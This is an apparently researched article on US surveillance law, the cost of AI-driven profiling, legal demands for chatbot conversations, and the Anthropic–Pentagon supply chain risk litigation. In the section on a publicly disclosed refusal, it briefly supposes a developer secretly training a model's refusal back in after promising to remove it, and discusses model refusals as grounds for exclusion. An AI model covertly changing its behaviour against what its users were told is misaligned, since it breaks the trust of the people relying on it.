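Monitoring can also stay inside the customer's system. On the NHS platform, outside administrators work under role-based permissions and full audit logging, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*. Claude Gov's risk scores would be useful to an inspector even if Anthropic never saw them. In the earlier example, an agency sends a million requests a day, 100 of them forbidden. An inspector who reads 300 requests at random has about a 3% chance of finding even one violation. If the inspector instead reads 300 of the roughly 5,100 requests that the classifier flagged, five or six will be violations. The check still depends on the inspector being independent of the people who typed the requests.

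An outside auditor would be more independent but would need real access. The NHS contract lets NHS England or an auditor it appoints examine Palantir's data processing. Byrne's office has no part in running the platform. It could find out that the paperwork was wrong once other people had raised concerns, but it couldn't tell whether the engineers needed their access. When NHS England told Byrne that supplier access was technically necessary, she replied, in remarks reproduced by SoylentNews, that "we are not in a position to independently verify that assessment".

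An auditor also has to be able to trust the logs. To make later tampering detectable, the agency's system can compute a short code called a hash from each log entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every hash after it. The agency could send the developer only the latest hash each day, which reveals practically nothing about the prompts. Years later, a cleared auditor could recompute the hashes and compare them with the developer's copies to see whether anyone had altered the log. This wouldn't detect requests that the system never logged, so the auditor would also have to inspect the software.

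A developer could accept a yearly finding from such an auditor instead of seeing any prompts. The auditor might tell the developer only whether the agency had broken the terms, and give the details to the inspector general. None of the contract terms OpenAI or Anthropic have made public provide for this. Contracts would also need more precise bans, because an auditor can't check for breaches of a ban on "mass" surveillance until the contract says how many people count as "mass".

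## Government access to data about people

No US federal statute defines how many people an agency must watch for it to count as "mass surveillance". US law regulates how the government obtains records much more closely than how it uses them. An agency can use an AI company's model to analyse data it has bought or collected about people, or it can demand that the company hand over people's conversations with the model.

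### When the government needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant for a search, which means persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they share with a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the government carried out a search when it obtained seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used.

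In the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine justices extended this protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google eventually named three users, and prosecutors charged one of them, Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around twenty metres. The government argued that obtaining data for such a short period was not a search, and that Chatrie had shared the data with Google voluntarily. The Court rejected both arguments but left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

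Justice Alito warned in dissent that the ruling would "send seismic waves" through Fourth Amendment law. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* argues more persuasively that the Court mainly removed the time limit in *Carpenter*.

### What an agency can buy instead

In both cases the government had forced a company to hand over records. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that neither decision settled whether an agency needs a warrant to buy such records.

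Agencies can buy so much data because of a gap in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that the Act stops phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government, but doesn't cover data brokers, which barely existed in 1986. A company can therefore sell the records to a broker, which can sell them to an agency.

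The Pentagon regularly buys data about people. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology described its purchases in a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, and staff needed only the agency's internal approval to search it. Special Operations Command bought a tool called Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Other parts of the Pentagon bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits. X-Mode, a broker that sold to the military, got its data from apps including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app.

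The agencies have argued that none of this requires a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, suggested that a seller can consent to the sale without asking the people the data describes, and that intelligence work may be a "special need" exempt from the usual warrant rule. A Department manual from 2016 lets staff intentionally collect publicly available information about Americans if they reasonably believe it is necessary for a Department function. The Department counts information as publicly available if the public can buy it.

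These arguments predate *Chatrie*, which makes it much harder to claim that people have no privacy interest in their phone locations. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that it makes little sense for that interest to depend on whether the government paid for the data. Laperruque worked on the brief supporting Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral reader of the case, but he and Ringrose seem right about the privacy interest, because few people who install a weather app mean to let the military know where they sleep. The agencies' best remaining argument is that a warrant lets the government force someone to give up records, whereas brokers sell them voluntarily.

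Courts may not decide for years whether agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, since agencies make these purchases in secret and people seldom learn enough to sue. Congress could act faster by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban such purchases. The House passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

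Intelligence agencies also pick up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them make US communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the procedures once a year but does not approve each target. The programme has nearly 300,000 targets, according to a publication co-written by the ACLU. When a target emails someone in the United States, the agency gets both sides of the conversation. Analysts can then search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

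The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March, so they last until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. Yahoo tested a similar rule in 2008 by refusing to obey an order after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, and it lost.

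Congress has not agreed on a replacement. In April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029, with extra checks on the FBI's searches for information about Americans, such as approval by an FBI lawyer. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Seven Republicans joined the Democrats in that vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). A rival bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about an American.

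By November, supporters of renewal wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Opponents objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article dated 4 December, reports that the dispute was still unresolved on 18 November. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target after March. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

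Supporters say the searches for Americans are useful. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, cites an official account of how the searches helped diplomats negotiating the release of US hostages. This is a good reason to allow such searches, though a judge might well have approved a warrant for some of them. Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court in 2019 and a New York judge in December 2024 gave support to a warrant requirement, while the special surveillance court has rejected it.

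A model could make the rules on searches easier to avoid, even by accident. The rules apply when an analyst uses a term, such as a name, to retrieve an American's messages. If the analyst instead asks a model to read a foreign target's whole correspondence and profile everyone in it, the model will profile the Americans even though no one typed their names. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites press reports that the surveillance court had criticised agencies for a simpler version of this, using filters to find Americans' messages without logging it as a search. The FBI says that more than 99% of its searches comply with the rules, but that figure is less reassuring if staff can search without leaving a record to check.

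### The argument that AI changes what the law permits

Amodei's objection that existing law "was not written to address" AI surveillance is easiest to understand with data that agencies buy. An agency with fifty analysts and records of ten million people's movements could look closely at only a few of those people, so lawmakers could let agencies hold such records without exposing most people to much scrutiny. If a model can read all the records, the same law allows far more surveillance.

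The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about phones in *Carpenter*, extending Fourth Amendment protection to cell-tower records partly because they let the government "effortlessly" compile a detailed history of anyone's movements. That limit came from a court, whereas Anthropic wanted to set one in a contract.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. In a post that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". On this view, lawmakers and judges set the limits that the Department follows.

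Parnell's assurance is hard to evaluate because "mass surveillance" has no legal definition. If he would not apply the term to buying location data on millions of Americans, he did not rule out the practice that worried Amodei. The appeal to lawmakers is stronger, because Congress has known for years that agencies buy this data and could vote to ban the practice.

In the civil-liberties brief, the ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology question whether "lawful" is much of a limit when the executive branch decides in secret what it means. Their best example is the phone-records programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A statute let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign-intelligence investigations. Officials secretly interpreted this to cover records of nearly every phone call in the country, reasoning that a few might be useful. The two groups expect similar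 claims about AI, because an agency could call any large dataset relevant if a model might find a pattern in it. They add that people who sue over secret surveillance often lose because they can't prove the government watched them.

Congress ended the bulk phone-records programme in 2015, which shows that lawmakers can correct an abuse once they know about it. But the public debate started only after a leak, whereas a contractual ban would have applied from the first day.

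The brief acknowledges a gap in Anthropic's position in a footnote. Press reports suggested that the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which may include Americans' messages collected under Section 702. Amodei therefore seems to have been much more worried about data the government buys than about messages it intercepts, although both can end up in the same profile.

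More than two dozen groups have since made the cost argument to Congress. In a November letter on Section 702, they wrote that AI tools make it "cheaper and easier than ever" to compile and analyse Americans' data (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*).

### A month of phone locations

Suppose the Pentagon buys a month of phone locations for a port city. A counter-intelligence analyst looking for a possible foreign spy wants to know who has been spending time near the naval base. An ordinary database search finds 5,000 phones that stopped near the fence on at least three evenings. Each record has an advertising identifier but no name.

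The analyst can identify a phone's owner by finding where the phone is at night, looking up who lives there, and checking that person's job and social-media posts against the phone's movements. If this takes half an hour per phone, the analyst can identify the owners of the twenty most suspicious phones in ten hours. Doing this for all 5,000 phones would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and cost $150,000 at $60 an hour, so the analyst would never do it.

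A model with access to the same sources could profile every phone. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often less than a word. Suppose the model reads 20,000 tokens about each phone and writes a 1,000-token profile, at prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Each profile would cost 7.5 cents, so profiling all 5,000 phones would cost $375. Profiling ten million phones would cost $750,000, while analysts would need about 2,400 working years to do it. Even at ten times these prices, the model would be much cheaper than analysts.

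If the model identified the right person 95% of the time, 250 of the 5,000 profiles would describe somebody else. Checking every profile by hand would cancel much of the savings from using the model, so an agency in a hurry might not do it. Police have made this kind of error with face recognition. The civil-liberties groups count at least 12 people in the United States who were wrongly arrested after officers relied on a false match.

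No statute clearly stops the Pentagon from buying the file. The Fourth Amendment might prohibit the purchase after *Chatrie*, but no court has decided that question. The Pentagon's manual requires only a reasonable belief that the work is necessary, and looking for spies near a naval base would easily meet that standard. The Pentagon's lawyers could therefore approve all 5,000 profiles under an "all lawful uses" clause.

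Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" would probably forbid the job, though a government lawyer could argue that 5,000 people near one base are too few to count as mass surveillance. The ban would probably allow the analyst to ask about a single phone that had followed a submarine officer home. OpenAI's March wording, which mentions data bought from brokers, might forbid even that query if the analyst was deliberately tracking an American.

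The analyst might ask for a list of everyone who attended a protest outside the base. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, including the right to protest. An "all lawful uses" clause would not permit a list that breaks this rule. But the Act makes an exception for authorised law-enforcement work. If someone cut through the fence during the protest, investigators could say they needed the list to find witnesses, and the clause might then permit it. The size of the list would affect whether Anthropic's ban applied, but the cut fence would not.

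### Demands for conversations with a model

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and chatbot companies often keep the text. US investigators seek this text with much the same legal tools they use for email. Most of these tools come from the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it usually obtains |
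|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency | The user's name, contact and payment details, and login records |
| Court order for records | A judge who sees specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation | Other account records, but not the text of conversations |
| Search warrant | A judge who finds probable cause | Conversations and uploaded files |
| Preservation request | An investigator | Nothing at first; the company must keep what it has for 90 days, and the investigator can renew this for another 90 |
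| Emergency request | The company, which may decline | Whatever the company discloses to prevent death or serious injury |

It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. It protects customers of services that carry messages, or that store and process data for the public. Chatbots seem to fit the second category, because they process users' messages but don't deliver them to other people. A prosecutor could argue that this category covers only companies that use the text solely to provide the service, and some developers also train models on it.

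*Chatrie* makes this uncertainty less important, because a user may have constitutional protection even if the Act doesn't apply. The US Supreme Court compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even though they are stored on Google's servers. A chatbot conversation about a divorce seems at least as private. The government could answer that users want the company's system to read what they type. Laperruque and Ringrose see the question of whether someone shared data so that a company could use it as half of the Court's test. But a user who wants an answer from a program hasn't invited the company's staff or the police to read the conversation.

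OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts, while Google typically receives tens of thousands of requests from US authorities in a half-year. OpenAI's figure is an early one, and it reveals little about intelligence agencies' demands because US law lets companies report national-security demands only in broad numerical bands.

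In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's data. An undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting online with the suspected administrator of child-abuse websites, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. The warrant was for information about the person who had typed them. It was fairly narrow because the agent already had the prompts and they were distinctive. Police could also ask for the identity of everyone who had typed a question about a certain poison or abortion clinic, and the company would then have to search all its users' conversations. The Court did not decide in *Chatrie* how specific a warrant of that kind must be.

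The 2025 order requiring OpenAI to preserve conversations arose from newspapers' copyright claims, but the government can use a warrant to obtain conversations regardless of why a company kept them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order that June. In January 2026 he also upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identifying details removed. He said these differed from wiretapped phone calls, partly because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. Six months later, the Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning about phone locations, but that case involved a government search, not evidence in a private lawsuit.

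Investigators may be able to get a user's AI conversations without going to the company. In a New York fraud case, federal agents found a defendant's exchanges with Claude when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that attorney–client privilege did not protect the exchanges. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy had told users that the company might disclose their data to the authorities.

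Foreign users have less protection. On the prevailing view, the Fourth Amendment does not cover foreigners abroad whom the US government targets for surveillance. Section 702 applies to a broadly defined group of communications and cloud companies, though S. 3893 would narrow that definition. An AI company that stores a foreigner's conversations may fall within that group, and the government could then require it to hand over those conversations without a warrant.

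A developer's usage policy doesn't exempt it from any of these demands. Anthropic can't refuse a valid warrant for its users' conversations, even though it could refuse to sell Claude for mass surveillance. It can challenge the warrant in court, or delete conversations before anyone asks for them. It keeps flagged text for up to two years, which helps it catch misuse but also gives investigators more time to request that text.

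## Excluding a supplier as a security risk, and what the courts allowed

Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude for mass surveillance, and the Pentagon could buy another company's model instead, which is usually all a dissatisfied buyer does. In February and March 2026, the government also tried to stop its other agencies and its contractors from using Claude. It based part of this effort on Sections 3252 and 4713, which let officials exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Two courts have reviewed the government's actions and reached different results, partly because the two laws are worded differently.

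### The wording of the two laws

Congress passed the older law, now Section 3252, because it worried in 2010 that the global trade in computer technology had left military systems open to attack, for example by a supplier who hid malicious code in a part. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the risk as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2018 Congress passed Section 4713, which gives the head of any executive agency a similar power. The table compares the definitions of supply chain risk as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit quoted them.

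| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What is at risk | A national security system | Information-technology products that the law covers, and the information on them |
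| The effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works |

"Subvert" means to undermine, which implies hostility. "Manipulate" can mean either to handle something, such as clay, or to control someone by deception. Anthropic's appeal depended largely on which meaning of "manipulate" Congress intended.

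Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Under Section 3252, the defense secretary must also consult procurement officials beforehand and tell Congress which lesser measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Section 3252 doesn't require the secretary to warn the supplier. Judge Lin presumed that Congress left out a warning requirement because most hostile suppliers would be foreigners without a constitutional right to a warning.

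Section 4713 requires the agency to notify the supplier and let it respond before the agency head makes the finding. The agency head can postpone these steps if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then give notice as soon as practicable. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review it. Judge Lin therefore never ruled on the Section 4713 designation.

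### A refusal that everyone knows about

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away their passwords, and says so in its public documentation. A military cyber unit asks the model for some of these emails for a lawful operation against a foreign target, and it refuses.

To use Section 3252, the Pentagon would have to show that the developer might be an adversary and that the refusal was sabotage or subversion. This would be very difficult because the developer had publicly disclosed the limit before the Pentagon bought the model. Judge Lin read the law as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions" on contract terms. The Pentagon would have a much stronger case if the developer had promised to remove the refusal and then secretly trained it back in.

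Section 4713 is easier to satisfy. The developer is a "person", its training shaped the model's design, and the refusal denies the unit a function it wants. If "manipulate" simply means to shape or control, the refusal fits the definition, even though the developer was open about it. The Pentagon would still need to explain why it had to exclude the developer when the unit could use another model to write its emails, and a refusal this narrow would hardly justify removing the model from the payroll office.

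On this reading, nearly every frontier model fits the definition, because developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. The definition therefore does little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, so the other requirements must make that distinction. Whether they do depends largely on how closely a court examines an official's claim that exclusion was necessary.

### The measures of February and March

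The government took four measures against Anthropic within five days, and they differed enormously in reach.

| Measure | Whom it reached | Something it covered |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency | A housing regulator's use of Claude |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings, 27 February | Every company that does business with the US military | A boot supplier's use of Claude to answer its civilian customers |
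| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Claude in an intelligence-analysis system |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors' work for it | A contractor's use of Claude to write a report for the Army |

Trump posted his order on social media. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. The order also covered agencies with no role in national security.

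A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have prevented a company that sold paint to the Navy from renting office space to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, and argued that the court should therefore assume Hegseth had not meant it. Judge Lin declined, because the Pentagon could enforce the ban informally by giving no more work to companies that ignored it. The government's lawyers had also refused to agree to an order blocking the ban.

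The two designations were narrower. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. National Law Review links this order to the Section 4713 designation.

Companies reacted before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government did not rebut that estimate.

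### The injunction in March and the refusal in April

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon still did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but didn't ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

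Anthropic had also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation, but the court refused on 8 April. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

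The April order gives little indication of who was right on the law, because the judges were mainly deciding which side should bear the harm of waiting. The same three judges issued the order and heard the full case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). One of them, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, later dissented.

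### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Lin ruled in August that all three measures before her violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

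Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic had begun "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and listed this among the reasons its risk had risen. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media the day after Dario Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon had not yet started the formal designation process. Lin thought announcing the measures this way made sense only as a way to make a public example of the company.

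The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after it refused the contract term. This argument is stronger than Lin allowed. On 24 February, before Amodei had made his statement, Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic might well have received the same designation if it had refused in silence. But the press had been covering the dispute since January, and a refused defence contract doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to give up Claude. Anger at Anthropic's public criticism explains the breadth of the February measures better than any military need does.

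The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts use when officials restrict speech by government employees and contractors rather than the general public. That test weighs the speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that it didn't fit measures that reached far beyond the government's own contracts, but she applied it as an alternative and Anthropic still won. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.

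Anthropic claimed that the government had violated due process by giving it no warning. The Constitution generally requires the government to hear someone's side before taking away a legal right. Harm to a company's reputation doesn't trigger this requirement on its own, but Anthropic had also lost its right to be considered for federal work. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had held that, without a particular need for urgency, the Pentagon should have notified Hesai and let it respond before listing it.

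A warning could have made a difference in Anthropic's case, because the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to Claude Gov before Hegseth signed anything. Anthropic learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

Lin then found that Anthropic did not count as an adversary under Section 3252. The government argued that Anthropic's hostile statements and its question about a military operation suggested the company might sabotage a future model if it didn't get its way. Lin saw nothing to connect open disagreement with secret sabotage. She warned that if a stubborn or inquisitive supplier counted as an adversary, the limits Congress had put on the secretary's power would be meaningless.

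The Pentagon had also skipped several of the law's steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measures were available, but the record contained no discussion of such measures. His identical letters to six congressional committees also left out the required discussion. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it. He said a reorganisation had given the task to his office, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulations.

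The timing suggested that the Pentagon had made its decision before looking for reasons. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday. The government argued that the mistakes were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision anyway. Lin answered that better information might have changed his mind. The Pentagon could have taken a fairly obvious lesser measure and used its ordinary buying powers to remove Claude from its national security systems. Anthropic had offered to help.

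The government won on a few points. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five agencies, including NASA, had taken only interim steps. She granted a permanent injunction on the rest.

Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. It can presumably also turn away any company that won't accept "all lawful uses". Lin objected to the penalties added on top of the choice of supplier.

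### Why the Pentagon won on appeal

At the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words beside it, such as "sabotage", and so should cover only hostile acts like planting malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. The majority found that the word does not consistently suggest bad intent, according to National Law Review. Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

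The text gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, which suggests that the others don't all require malice. In 2018 it also chose "any person" instead of copying "an adversary" from the older law. But the neutral meaning of "manipulate" is very broad. A software company that adds a password screen would count as manipulating its product to deny somebody its use, and it would be strange to call this a supply chain risk.

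The majority found the Pentagon's fear justified, citing Claude's built-in restrictions and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState reports that press articles Anthropic itself put into the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The D.C. Circuit said the dispute had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

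The dispute is fairly weak evidence because Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The restrictions are stronger evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply new versions.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter an essential technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. But the military depends on many suppliers with that power, so the argument doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular had to be excluded. The judges' remarks in May had the same weakness. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals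 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", but both descriptions apply equally well to the models the Pentagon was buying instead.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by giving Anthropic prompt notice of the exclusion and then a fair chance to contest it. The majority accepted Hegseth's finding, which Anthropic had questioned, that immediate exclusion was the only reasonable option.

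Judge Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She had openly criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says in its case summary that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary very probably omits the word "not" by mistake, since a judge who thought Anthropic met the definition would have agreed with the majority on the main question.

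### Where the two rulings conflict

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, because a company can be a "person" without being an adversary, and can manipulate a product, in the neutral sense of the word, without subverting it. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions.

The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. A court could explain most of the difference by holding that the Pentagon excluded Claude because of the contract, while the order to all agencies and the ban on private dealings punished Anthropic for its criticism. But Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. It is hard to see how his motives for the two designations could have differed.

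He may have had both motives. In that case, the legal test is whether the government would have acted anyway, and Lin thought it had failed to prove that it would have. The February ultimatum suggests that Anthropic would have faced some exclusion from Pentagon work whatever it said in public, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view of the narrow measure and Lin's view of the broad ones.

The courts disagreed about whether a hearing after the exclusion was enough for due process. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice in an emergency, and Hegseth declared one. But a statute can't excuse the government from the Constitution, so the emergency has to be real. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic on 4 March. Removing software that a military relies on takes time, so a slow removal doesn't prove there was no danger. But if the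 Pentagon could wait up to six months to remove Claude, it could probably have given Anthropic a week to answer the accusations. The D.C. Circuit accepted the late notice, which also looks generous to the Pentagon in light of that court's decision on Hesai.

The courts also differed on whether lesser measures were available, a finding that both laws require in nearly the same form. Lin would not accept a bare statement that none was available. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding, which makes the requirement a much weaker check on future exclusions.

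Neither court can overrule the other. Appeals from Lin's ruling go to the Ninth Circuit, so both rulings can remain in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* tells contractors to keep obeying the Section 4713 restrictions despite Anthropic's victory in California.

### Which contractors the appeal ruling reaches

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, called the September decision troubling. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. The order against Claude does not reach every contractor, though some people say the ruling does. Their claim is much closer to the truth about the court's reasoning.

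A shipbuilder with a Navy contract can't put Claude into navigation software for the Navy or use it to write the maintenance manual that the contract requires. Its civilian ferry division can use Claude to answer customers, because that isn't Pentagon work and Lin struck down Hegseth's wider ban. A company that works only for the Department of Agriculture is unaffected. That department could also exclude Claude under Section 4713, but its secretary would have to make a separate finding.

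The order is harder to apply to systems that the shipbuilder uses for both military and civilian work. Its personnel department may use a scheduling program that includes Claude to assign workers to both warships and ferries. National Law Review advises contractors to look for indirect uses like this and to be careful about what they certify to the government. A cautious company may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to prove which uses are separate from its Navy work. The order may therefore keep Claude out of a good deal of civilian work that it doesn't legally cover.

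The court's reasoning also applies to products other than AI. A mapping company that blurs certain sites, or a phone maker that won't build a way around its own encryption, shapes what its product will do and may frustrate a lawful government request. An agency head could call either company a supply chain risk without alleging bad faith. The agency head would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, and the supplier could challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit. After the September ruling, though, a supplier has less reason to expect the judges to examine those findings closely.

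Agencies could already exclude suppliers they consider irresponsible through debarment, which normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond, and usually lasts no more than three years. Under the majority's reading, an official may prefer to use Section 4713 against a supplier who is merely difficult, because an emergency finding lets the official act before hearing from the supplier.

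### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case together (en banc). A majority of them must agree, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

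In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argues that Congress's statements show it had different threats in mind when it passed the law. This would help Anthropic if the full court is willing to consider them, though Frazier accepts that such statements can't settle a case alone. The majority's supporters can answer that Congress voted on the words "any person" and "manipulate", regardless of what its members said about them.

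A think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to let the ruling stand. Its brief cites Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Those warnings may be a good reason for the government to be careful with Anthropic's models, but they also apply to its competitors' models.

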